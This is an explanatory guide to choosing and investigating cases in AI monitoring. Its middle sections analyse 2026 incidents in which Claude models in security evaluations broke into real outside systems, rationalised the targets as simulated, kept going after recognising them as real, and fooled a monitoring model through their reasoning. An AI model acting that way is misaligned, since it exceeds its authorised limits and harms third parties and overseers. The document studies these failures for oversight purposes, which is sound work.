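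Most-different cases share the suspected cause and the outcome but little else. For example, a teenager's homework session and an accountant's tax questions might both end in dangerous advice after the chatbot used its memory. This is weak evidence that memory was responsible, because the two cases may also share an unmeasured cause. Such comparisons are better for ruling out necessary causes. If the chatbot had given the accountant dangerous advice without using its memory, memory could not be necessary for the failure.

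### When to test the statistical model and when to rebuild it

A team with seven rules still has to decide where to start. *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research* (Lieberman, 2005) proposes a procedure in which how well the statistical model fits the data determines what kind of case study comes next.

If the model fits well and the result holds up under reasonable changes to it, the analyst uses case studies to test the model. The analyst chooses cases close to the line, with widely different values of the suspected cause, and reads them to see whether that cause produced the outcome. If the fit is poor, the analyst uses case studies to help rebuild the model. This means reading cases far from the line, with some close to it for comparison, looking for what the model is missing, and fitting a new model to all the data.

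Most monitoring teams will probably start by rebuilding, because rare failures are hard to predict from the few things a log records. In the example, if scores have a standard deviation of 8, length accounts for only about 6% of their variation. Suppose the team reads five short conversations with dangerous replies and finds that in four of them the user had pasted in a long exchange from an earlier session. The log counted 10 messages, but the chatbot was responding to several hundred. The team can correct the measure of length and refit the line. If the fit is now good, the team can turn to typical cases and check whether length has its apparent effect. It should also test the corrected measure on other conversations, since it chose the correction to explain these five.

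Critics have found two weaknesses in this procedure. First, a faulty model can misclassify cases as typical or deviant. *What You See and What You Get* (Rohlfing, 2008) shows that under some circumstances an analyst who nests case studies in a faulty model gains nothing and may do worse than with one method alone. Second, a conversation can fit the line for reasons other than its length. *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously* (Hertog, 2021) points out that a statistical model estimates an average effect, and the effect may be much stronger in some cases than in others. A 600-message conversation that scores 35, exactly as expected, may owe its score entirely to the user's insistence rather than its length. An analyst who reads it and finds no gradual decline might wrongly conclude that length never matters.

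To reduce that risk, Hertog recommends testing an expected mechanism on cases where the outcome is stronger than predicted, such as a 600-message conversation that scores 70. If length causes harm in some conversations, the effect is more likely to be visible in these cases. He also recommends comparing cases in pairs. Neither step removes the uncertainty, because nobody can observe how the same conversation would have gone if it had been shorter.

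### Which rules support causal conclusions

In *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to test how often different rules for choosing cases lead to the right answer about a cause. They generated artificial cases whose outcome depended on a cause of interest with a true effect of 1, one confounder (another factor that affects the outcome) and random noise. They used each of 11 rules to choose two cases from a pool, and estimated the effect by dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in cause. They repeated this for 1,000 samples in each setting.

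The table gives results for a pool of 100 cases in which the cause is unrelated to the confounder. The error is the typical distance from the true effect, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| How the pair was chosen | Error (true effect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Large difference in cause, small difference in confounder | 0.36 |
| Largest difference in cause | 0.41 |
| Large differences in cause and outcome, small difference in confounder | 1.6 |
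| Large differences in cause and outcome | 2.0 |
| Smallest difference in confounder | 6.9 |
| Largest difference in outcome | 12.8 |
| At random | 17.3 |

The best rule is a version of the most-similar rule. Choosing cases by outcome performed poorly on its own and made otherwise effective rules worse. The pair with the most different outcomes often differs partly by chance, but the analyst attributes the whole difference to the cause.

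Plümper and colleagues report that the best rule can be up to a hundred times as accurate as the worst. Their ranking of the rules is more reliable than that ratio. When two random cases have almost the same value of the cause, the calculation divides by a number close to zero and gives an absurd estimate. A few such estimates dominate the average, so the error for random pairs varies between 6 and 17 as the pool changes size, with no clear pattern.

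Even the best rule is accurate only in favourable conditions. Its error doubled to 0.71 when the cause and the confounder were very closely correlated, and reached 1.29, more than the effect being estimated, when the cause varied little and so explained little of the outcome. The error fell from 0.52 to 0.36 as the pool grew from 20 cases to 100, so a company with millions of records has an advantage. But the better rules' errors roughly doubled when the outcome was a yes or no, which is how most classifiers label a conversation. A team that plans to compare cases should therefore keep graded scores.

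A team that wants to know whether long conversations cause harm should pair a very long conversation with a very short one on the same topic, with the same model version and similar users. It should choose both before looking at the scores. It should use the pair to learn how the effect comes about, and estimate the size of the effect from the scores it has for thousands of other conversations.

Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, compared nine methods by simulation and found that simple random sampling, influential cases and diverse cases generally did best. Their result on random choice seems to contradict that of Plümper and colleagues, who see no conflict because random choice performs poorly with two cases and improves with more. The number of cases needed for random choice to work well depends on how much the cases differ and how strong the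 effect is.

Herron and Quinn found that for studies of only one or two cases, a simple method did about as well as more complicated ones. The analyst sorts all cases into a two-by-two table, by cause and outcome, and picks cases from the largest cell. This may be sensible for estimating an average effect, but the largest cell in a chatbot's logs would almost always be short conversations that went well, which are of little use for investigating rare harm.

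### Discovery needs different rules

Plümper and colleagues say their advice is for testing causes that an analyst already suspects and should not be extended to research that looks for new ideas. Monitoring teams often don't know what they are looking for, and much of their reading is therefore a search for new ideas.

*The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme* (Seawright, 2016) uses statistical modelling and simulation to compare rules for selecting cases that lead to discoveries. Deviant cases and cases with extreme values of the main suspected cause were best for a broad range of goals. Typical cases, most-similar cases and cases with extreme outcomes were much less useful than researchers had assumed. *Case Selection after Regression* (Seawright, 2016) lists the goals, which include discovering measurement errors, omitted factors, the pathway from cause to outcome, and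 reasons why an effect is stronger in some cases than in others.

The right rule also depends on which of these the team hopes to find. In the 2025 slides, Seawright rates deviant cases as good for finding errors in the recorded outcome but only mixed for errors in the recorded cause. If a classifier gives a harmless conversation a score of 90, the error becomes part of the residual, so conversations with large residuals include more than their share of these errors. Cases with extreme values of the cause are good for finding errors in the recorded cause but poor for finding errors in the recorded outcome. For instance, the longest conversation in the log may turn out to be two users' sessions joined by a fault. Extreme outcomes do well for two of the four goals in the slides, finding errors in the recorded outcome and finding hidden confounders, so a team shouldn't rule them out.

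A newer rule combines selecting extreme cases with matching. Galvin and Seawright (2023), in *Surprising Causes*, suggest choosing cases where the main cause has the most surprising value, given everything else the analyst knows. If the main cause is conversation length, a 600-message conversation about a train timetable is surprising, while a long conversation with a companion chatbot is not. The timetable conversation may have continued for a reason the team hasn't considered.

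### Where Clio and the safety classifiers disagreed

Anthropic has used the logic of deviant cases to look for errors in its own classifiers, though it chose groups of conversations instead of single ones. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with Claude and grouped them by topic using Clio. For each group, they compared the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged with the average concern score, from 1 to 5, that Claude had given the group's conversations.

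The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across the groups (1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly). The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The groups worth examining were those where the two measures disagreed.

Some groups had many flags but low concern scores, which suggested false alarms. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain the kind of personal details that also appear when someone is tracking a person. They had also flagged ordinary programming questions that touched on security or networks, and combat statistics for characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which are full of references to weapons and damage.

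Other groups had high concern scores and few flags, which suggested missed violations. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when users asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused the request, so a missed flag doesn't mean it produced the harmful text.

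The engineers could not have learned any of this from an overall error rate. If they knew only that the classifier was wrong about 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, they would not know that it mistakes a paladin's sword for a threat, which is a specific error they can work on fixing.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern scores as ground truth in this comparison, but a language model had assigned them. When the two measures disagree, either may be wrong, so a person still has to read some of the conversations. If both measures miss the same kind of harm, the group looks typical. A group's average can also hide one seriously harmful conversation among hundreds of harmless ones.

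### A plan for twenty cases

A monitoring team needs more than one rule for choosing cases. Seawright and Gerring see no reason not to combine rules, and the illustrative plan below does so for the chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice. The plan assumes the team knows of three cases of severe harm.

| Kind of case | Number | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 (all of them) | Losing the worst harm in an average |
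| Deviant | 5 | Wrong labels and unknown causes |
| Diverse | 4 | An explanation that holds in only one setting |
| Typical | 4 | Blaming features that harmless conversations share |
| Random, unflagged | 4 | Common problems that the classifier doesn't recognise |

The team studies all three severe cases because preventing a fourth death or serious injury matters more than having a more representative sample. With only three, sampling is also unnecessary and could leave out the most informative case. If there were thirty, the team would have to choose among them, and the diverse rule would be a sensible way to do so.

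Of the five deviant cases, three could have replies far worse than the line predicts, and two could have replies far better. The better ones are easy to forget. An 800-message conversation with a distressed user in which every reply was sound may show which safeguard worked, and the team can ask why it failed in other conversations. The team should also include at least one conversation where the classifier and a second judge disagree, as Anthropic did with its groups.

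For the four diverse cases, the team draws one confirmed failure at random from each of four settings, such as health, relationships, money and role-play. Suppose the severe cases all involve medicines, and the team concludes that the chatbot fails because it accepts users' claims of professional knowledge. That explanation is at best incomplete if the failures about money and relationships involve no such claims.

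#### Matched non-failures

The four typical cases are conversations that went well, and the team matches each to a failure. The line predicts a score below 50 for any conversation shorter than 900 messages, so most conversations that resemble a failure are not failures, and a match will usually be a typical case. The team can match three of the four to the severe cases and the fourth to one of the deviant cases.

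Suppose that in one severe case a user claimed to be a nurse, and the chatbot then recommended a dangerous dose. The matched conversation concerns the same medicine, with the same model version and a similar number of messages. That user also claimed to be a nurse, but the chatbot refused, so the claim alone wasn't enough to cause the failure. When the team compares the two conversations, it notices that the first user had also pasted in what looked like a prescription. Without the second conversation, the team might have blamed the claim and spent months training the chatbot to be more skeptical of users who say they are nurses.

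The team should match only on things that were settled before the failure, such as the topic and the number of messages up to that point. If the chatbot's bad advice prolonged the conversation, matching on total length will pair the failure with the wrong conversations. The team also chose these pairs by their outcomes, which Plümper and colleagues found unreliable for testing a cause, though Seawright and Gerring accept pairs of this kind for exploration. The prescription is therefore a possible cause to investigate, and two conversations differ in so many ways that it could easily be a coincidence.

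#### Four records that nobody flagged

The best argument for reading records that raised no alarm comes from hospitals. *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Whittington and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of finding harm to patients in three leading US hospitals. In 795 patient records, staff reports had identified four adverse events, an automatic set of indicators had identified 35, and reviewers who went through the records with a structured method found 354, according to *Study Hospital Errors Occurring 10 Times More Than Previously Detected* (Becker's ASC). The US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) designed the method for randomly selected records and a limited reading time.

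Harm was common in those hospitals, so reviewers could find it in a few hundred records. Reading four unflagged conversations is likely to reveal only very common problems. If 30% of unflagged conversations have a problem that the classifier doesn't recognise, the chance that at least one of the four has it is 76%. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance is 0.04%. Even if all four are clean, up to 53% of the rest could have a problem, at 95% confidence, so the team can't use them to estimate the classifier's recall. That estimate still requires a quick check of thousands of records. Investigators read the four closely to learn about ordinary use, which they may otherwise know only from complaints.

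#### Fixing the plan before reading

The team should write down the plan before anyone opens a conversation. The plan should include the formula for each rule, the version of the data, the method of random selection and the order in which to fill the places, which matters because one conversation may qualify under two rules. If a log is incomplete, the next conversation on the list should replace it. Without a fixed replacement rule, investigators can find reasons to swap out cases they consider dull, and the twenty will drift back towards vivid ones.

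Gerring and Cojocaru (2016), in *Selecting Cases for Intensive Analysis*, are more cautious about formulas. They conclude that algorithmic selection is valuable in certain circumstances but probably shouldn't settle the final choice unless the sample is medium-sized. When a share is only three to five cases, a formula can easily pick two nearly identical conversations. A person may reasonably replace one, as long as they decide before reading either in full and record the reason.

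A fixed plan also helps the team avoid overstating its findings. Because the team chose how many cases of each kind to study, it can't treat those shares as rates. If three of the twenty cases are severe, that doesn't mean 15% of failures are severe. Investigators who start out exploring also often end up with a definite hypothesis, which they can't properly test on the cases that suggested it. Seawright and Gerring regard this as normal, and advise researchers either to say that the work was exploratory or to design a new study. If the twenty cases suggest that pasted prescriptions get around the chatbot's safeguards, the team should test that on conversations it hasn't yet read.

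## Investigating an incident and searching the records for others like it

Once a team has chosen a case, it has to find out what happened, why, and whether it has happened elsewhere. The team preserves the record, builds a timeline, lists rival explanations and tests what each one predicts. It then writes a case definition, a set of rules for what counts as the same kind of failure. It searches all its records using the definition and revises the definition based on the results.

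In 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed example. In four separate incidents, Claude models entered real computer systems belonging to outside organisations during security tests. Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, described three of the incidents. A much longer assessment that Anthropic published in September added the fourth and changed the explanation.

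These incidents occurred in test runs rather than customer use. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions, and they had been instructed to attack something. The incidents show what some models did in that situation, but they don't measure how often models do the same in deployment.

### Preserving the record and building a timeline

Investigators should copy the record before interpreting any of it. For an AI agent, the record includes the prompts, every action and its result, the environment settings, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out the chain of thought and the browser history. Investigators should also keep the exact version of the model, because they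 may want to run it again.

Old records also matter, because the fourth incident happened in January 2026 and Anthropic didn't find it until August. A company that deleted such logs after six months would have missed it. Outsiders might never have reported these incidents. Of the three organisations affected by the first three, Anthropic had reached two by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered another company's systems.

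A timeline puts the model's reasoning, its actions and outside events in one sequence. Building one is hard because each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours and some contained about 2,000 actions. In one run, the test environment automatically shut down the model's target partway through, and the model then started looking elsewhere. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. An investigator who began reading at the intrusion would miss both events, and probably wouldn't ask whether the intrusions happened because the models had an impossible task and no way to stop.

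### Four tests for an explanation

Process tracing is a method from political science for explaining a single event. The investigator works out what evidence a proposed cause should have left at each step, then checks whether it is there. The investigator has to compare at least two explanations, because most evidence fits more than one.

One explanation for Anthropic's incidents is that a model mistook real systems for simulated ones and would have stopped if it had known they were real. Another is that it would have continued either way and that its remarks about a simulation were excuses. Both explanations fit the fact that it kept going, so to choose between them, the investigator needs evidence that is likely under one and unlikely under the other.

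The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. They differ in how much an explanation gains by passing and loses by failing. Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers:

probability after passing = (prior × chance if true) / (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

The prior is the probability the investigator gave the explanation before seeing the evidence. The two chances are how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false.

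Suppose the investigator starts at 50% for the mistaken-belief explanation. A model that really believed it was in a simulation would say so in its reasoning perhaps 95% of the time. A model making excuses might say so half the time. If the reasoning includes such a remark, the probability of mistaken belief rises to (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 66%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 9%. This is a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible but which does little to confirm it.

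The table compares all four tests from the same starting point. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A straw in the wind, such as a confident tone in the model's remarks, barely changes the result. A smoking gun would be a message in which the model asked the test's operators whether a system was real before touching it. A model looking for excuses would hardly ever send such a message, so finding one would be strong evidence of an honest mistake. Its absence would mean little, because many honestly mistaken models would never ask. Doubly decisive evidence, which is rare, would distinguish between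 the two explanations whichever way it turned out. The closest example here would be an experiment in which learning the truth either stops the model almost every time or almost never does.

The chances are judgements, so investigators should write them down before they look at the evidence. They should also avoid counting the same evidence more than once. If a model writes fifty times that it is in a simulation, the later remarks may only repeat the first, and applying Bayes' rule to all fifty would make investigators more certain than the transcript justifies.

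### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic favoured the explanation that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The main evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. The explanation had passed a hoop test, which keeps an explanation viable without confirming it, but Anthropic treated the result as a smoking gun, which would strongly confirm it.

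Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company and carried on. The July account acknowledged this and attributed it to an assumption that the company was part of the exercise.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two suspected alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also conceded that in July it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said.

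The revision rested on several kinds of evidence, mostly about Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of information from the run, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real for about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why it dismissed them.

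The researchers also cut the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%, even though signs of a real system had kept accumulating. A model that was honestly learning from this evidence should have acknowledged the possibility more often, not less.

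Such answers are unreliable on their own. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read its reply. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave further hints of doubt, but they can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

### Replaying a transcript with altered evidence

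The most informative experiments were replays. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. They then compared how often the model took the harmful action with and without the change. When a replay lasted several steps, another model usually simulated the responses of the outside systems.

Each explanation predicts that a different change will stop the model.

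| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It mistook real systems for simulated ones | Stronger signs of reality will stop it | Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted about as often (roughly 45%) |
| It thought it had permission | A notice refusing permission will stop it, but signs of reality won't | Opus 4.7's rate of action hardly changed with signs of reality (69% to 67%), but fell to 23% with a notice and 0% with an operator's instruction |
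| It had no way to give up | Offering a way out will stop it | An internal research model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was down |
| It was carried along by its own activity | A reminder of the rules will work only briefly | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays straight after a reminder, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier |

The result for Mythos 5 in the first row is strong evidence against a simple mistake. If an investigator had judged it 10% likely under mistaken belief and 80% likely under the rival explanation (invented numbers again), the earlier 66% probability of mistaken belief would drop to about 19%. But the rival explanation doesn't quite fit either. When researchers inserted a line stating that a system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated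 way to do the same thing. Continuing despite strong evidence that a system is real, and stopping only when certain, is close to what people usually mean by recklessness.

Replays also cast doubt on Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better. Anthropic had based this on the newest of the three models, which stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

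### What replays can prove

Investigators who still have the model and the transcript can come close to rerunning an AI incident with one fact changed, which researchers can't do with a war or a revolution. They cut the transcript at some point, make the change there, and have the model continue. Everything before the cut is identical, so if the model behaves differently by more than chance, the change caused the difference. This partly solves a problem with comparing two similar conversations, which may differ in ways nobody has measured.

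The conclusion applies only from the cut onwards. A replayed model starts with everything in the transcript up to that point, including harmful actions it has already taken, and may continue because of them. An inserted line can also change the behaviour for a reason the researchers didn't intend. For example, a model that reads "this system is live" might take it as a hint from the operators to stop. Replays can establish which changes would have altered the behaviour, but not what the model believed during the original run, if "believed" is the right word.

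Replaying a transcript with a different model adds another difficulty, because the model has to continue from actions it didn't choose. Anthropic tried this with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never declined at a decision point in the research model's transcript. A team that tested only one of these points would have concluded that Opus 5 was either safe or worse than the model it was meant to improve on, depending on which point it tested.

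Anthropic therefore also ran new tests from the beginning, in simulated environments that resembled the incidents. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between Mythos 5 and its two successors is far too large to be chance, but these results don't show that the successors are better than the models before Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 scored 22%, even though it had attacked a real company in four test runs earlier in the year.

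The percentages also do not estimate how often any of these models would attack a real system, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke harmful behaviour and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. The two successors took severe actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. This conduct would be harmless if they could always recognise a real system, but dangerous if they mistook one for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

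Once investigators find a cause in a transcript, they can look for what produced it. Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning, but leaving some exercises out of training probably contributed. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and Anthropic had left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Because both versions started from the same point, comparing them gives better evidence of the effect of training than comparing separate models would. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out.

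### Writing a case definition

Epidemiologists investigating an outbreak decide early on who counts as a case, using symptoms, places and dates. They often grade cases as confirmed, probable or suspected, so that they can search widely without mixing certain cases with doubtful ones. A definition for incidents like Anthropic's might require three things:

- The run took place between stated dates, and the model could reach systems outside its test.
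- The model entered, copied from or changed a system that belonged to someone else.
- Nobody with the authority to do so had included that system in the test.

A case would be classed as confirmed if the owner or the network records established whose system it was. It would be probable if only the transcript indicated an outside owner, and suspected if the model had reached an outside system but its actions there were unclear.

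The definition should describe what happened and leave out why. If investigators had started from the Mythos 5 transcript and searched for runs in which a model called its environment a simulation, they would probably have missed two of the four incidents. Opus 4.7 described its target as real, and the model in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, never called its environment simulated. The search also could not have tested the explanation, because every case it found would have fitted it by definition.

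A team also has to set a severity threshold. Anthropic looked for incidents at least as serious as the ones it knew about, and its assessment doesn't give a count of milder ones. In August, Anthropic mentioned that models had exploited several faults in the setup of recent internal tests without compromising anything outside. A definition with several levels of severity would count these near misses separately. Near misses are probably more common than serious incidents, so a change in their number may be visible sooner.

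Borderline records will show where the definition is vague. For example, it may be unclear whether a model that tries a password and fails counts as having entered a system. The team should settle such questions, record any change to the definition, and apply the new version to all the records, including those it has already searched. Otherwise a change in the definition may look like a rise in cases.

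### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. AI agents did the searching, and the company identified three incidents within a day of starting. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed, including the fourth incident. The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to search, so a better classifier would not have prevented it.

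Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security and records from training. A simple filter first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Dividing the number of runs involved by the number of transcripts searched would give a misleading rate. The first three incidents involved six runs, or 1 in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. All four involved seven runs, or 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the second. The rate falls by a factor of almost 3,000 because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of records, most of which probably offered little opportunity for this kind of harm. A meaningful denominator would include only the runs in which a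 model could reach a real outside system and had a reason to attack it.

#### What four out of four proves

The second search found all four incidents that Anthropic knew about, but with so few incidents, its true recall could easily be much lower than 100%. The same reasoning as for the rule of three, worked out exactly, gives a 95% lower bound of about 47%, because a search with that recall would find all four incidents about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

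Even this bound is too high, because Anthropic designed the search with knowledge of those four incidents. If the search had missed one, the engineers would presumably have changed it until it found all four. The incidents also resemble one another, since all four happened in tests built by the same contractor. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but the runs aren't independent, since four of them were attempts at the same test and attacked the same company.

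The search still gives some evidence of how many similar incidents remain. If it had a 47% chance of finding each unknown incident, and there were five, it would have had only about a 4% chance of missing them all. So there are unlikely to be many more incidents much like the first four. For unfamiliar kinds of incident, the recall may be far lower. If it were 10%, and there were twenty such incidents, the search would have a 12% chance of missing them all.

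In the second stage, Claude could have been misled by the models' reasoning in the transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought convinced it that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. A model's excuses had similarly misled Anthropic's investigators in July. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but a team running such a search should review at least some transcripts with the reasoning removed.

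Planting test cases is a more practical way to measure the search's recall than reading unflagged transcripts at random. Even if 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts contained no incidents, there could still be about 47,000 among the 472 million that the first stage set aside. People who haven't seen the design of the search could write realistic transcripts of incidents, vary the setting and the model's stated reasons, and hide them among the real records. If they planted 29 cases and the search found them all, the lower bound on its recall for incidents of that kind would be 90%.

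### The UK investigation and METR's

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI examined 122 test runs of several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained such actions. If both counts cover the same runs, one of the other models' 79 runs did.

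The comparison shows that this kind of behaviour doesn't require an accidental internet connection. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had internet access by mistake, after Anthropic had told them they had none, whereas AISI had switched access on deliberately. The mistake may still have made the behaviour more likely in Anthropic's tests.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

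Both investigations found that what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings does not explain its behaviour well. The incidents were separate, but the investigations were not fully independent, because both teams studied the same model with simulated tests and follow-up questions. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, but in Anthropic's replays, telling it outright that a system was real stopped the original plan. The results may differ because of the wording, the target or when the model received the information.

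Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or a greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI found that the newer models more often said they were being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that their surroundings were fake, and less likely to do severe harm even when they did. Comparing old and new models only in runs where neither expressed suspicion could help test the two explanations, although a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

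METR is conducting an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. In September, Anthropic announced an initial term of eight weeks, which could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but these are separate from the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on that report alone, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that incident. For the other three, they will have to rely on Anthropic's account until METR reports.

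## Checking whether a good average hides failures in one setting: driverless cars

A team that has found several similar failures still needs to know how often the system encounters the situation where they happen. Driverless cars are an unusually complete example because outsiders can see both the failures and the amount of driving. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes if automation was active within 30 seconds of impact. Each report combines coded facts, such as speed and the worst injury, with a narrative of what happened. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, also publishes the miles its cars drive in each city. Outsiders have no comparable record of a chatbot's harmful replies or of the conversations that could have produced them.

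The record still has gaps. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and that companies other than Waymo publish little or none. The companies also write the narratives, nearly all of which contain redactions. One operator, Cruise, signed a consent order with NHTSA after it failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

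The reporting rules have changed too. Companies originally had to report any physical contact, and one reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set a minimum level of property damage, so the number of reports can fall without any change in the driving. Anyone comparing crash rates before and after the amendment has to allow for this.

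### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the about 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger cars in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Its researchers then raised the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The researchers also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

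Waymo counts a crash involving one of its cars if a report alleges an injury to anyone, whoever was at fault, provided the car was in traffic rather than parked and made contact in the crash. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it hit each other without touching it, the crash doesn't count. Police records apply the same rule to human drivers, so it favours Waymo only if its cars provoke more of these crashes than people do.

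Waymo did the analysis itself, but anyone can download the data, and journals have published papers on the methods. One of these is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. Instead of adding them to the human total, they removed trivial crashes from the driverless total. They reduced 1,692 federal records from all companies to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 by excluding those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred under manual control. They read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The two analyses are easiest to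 compare on injury crashes:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
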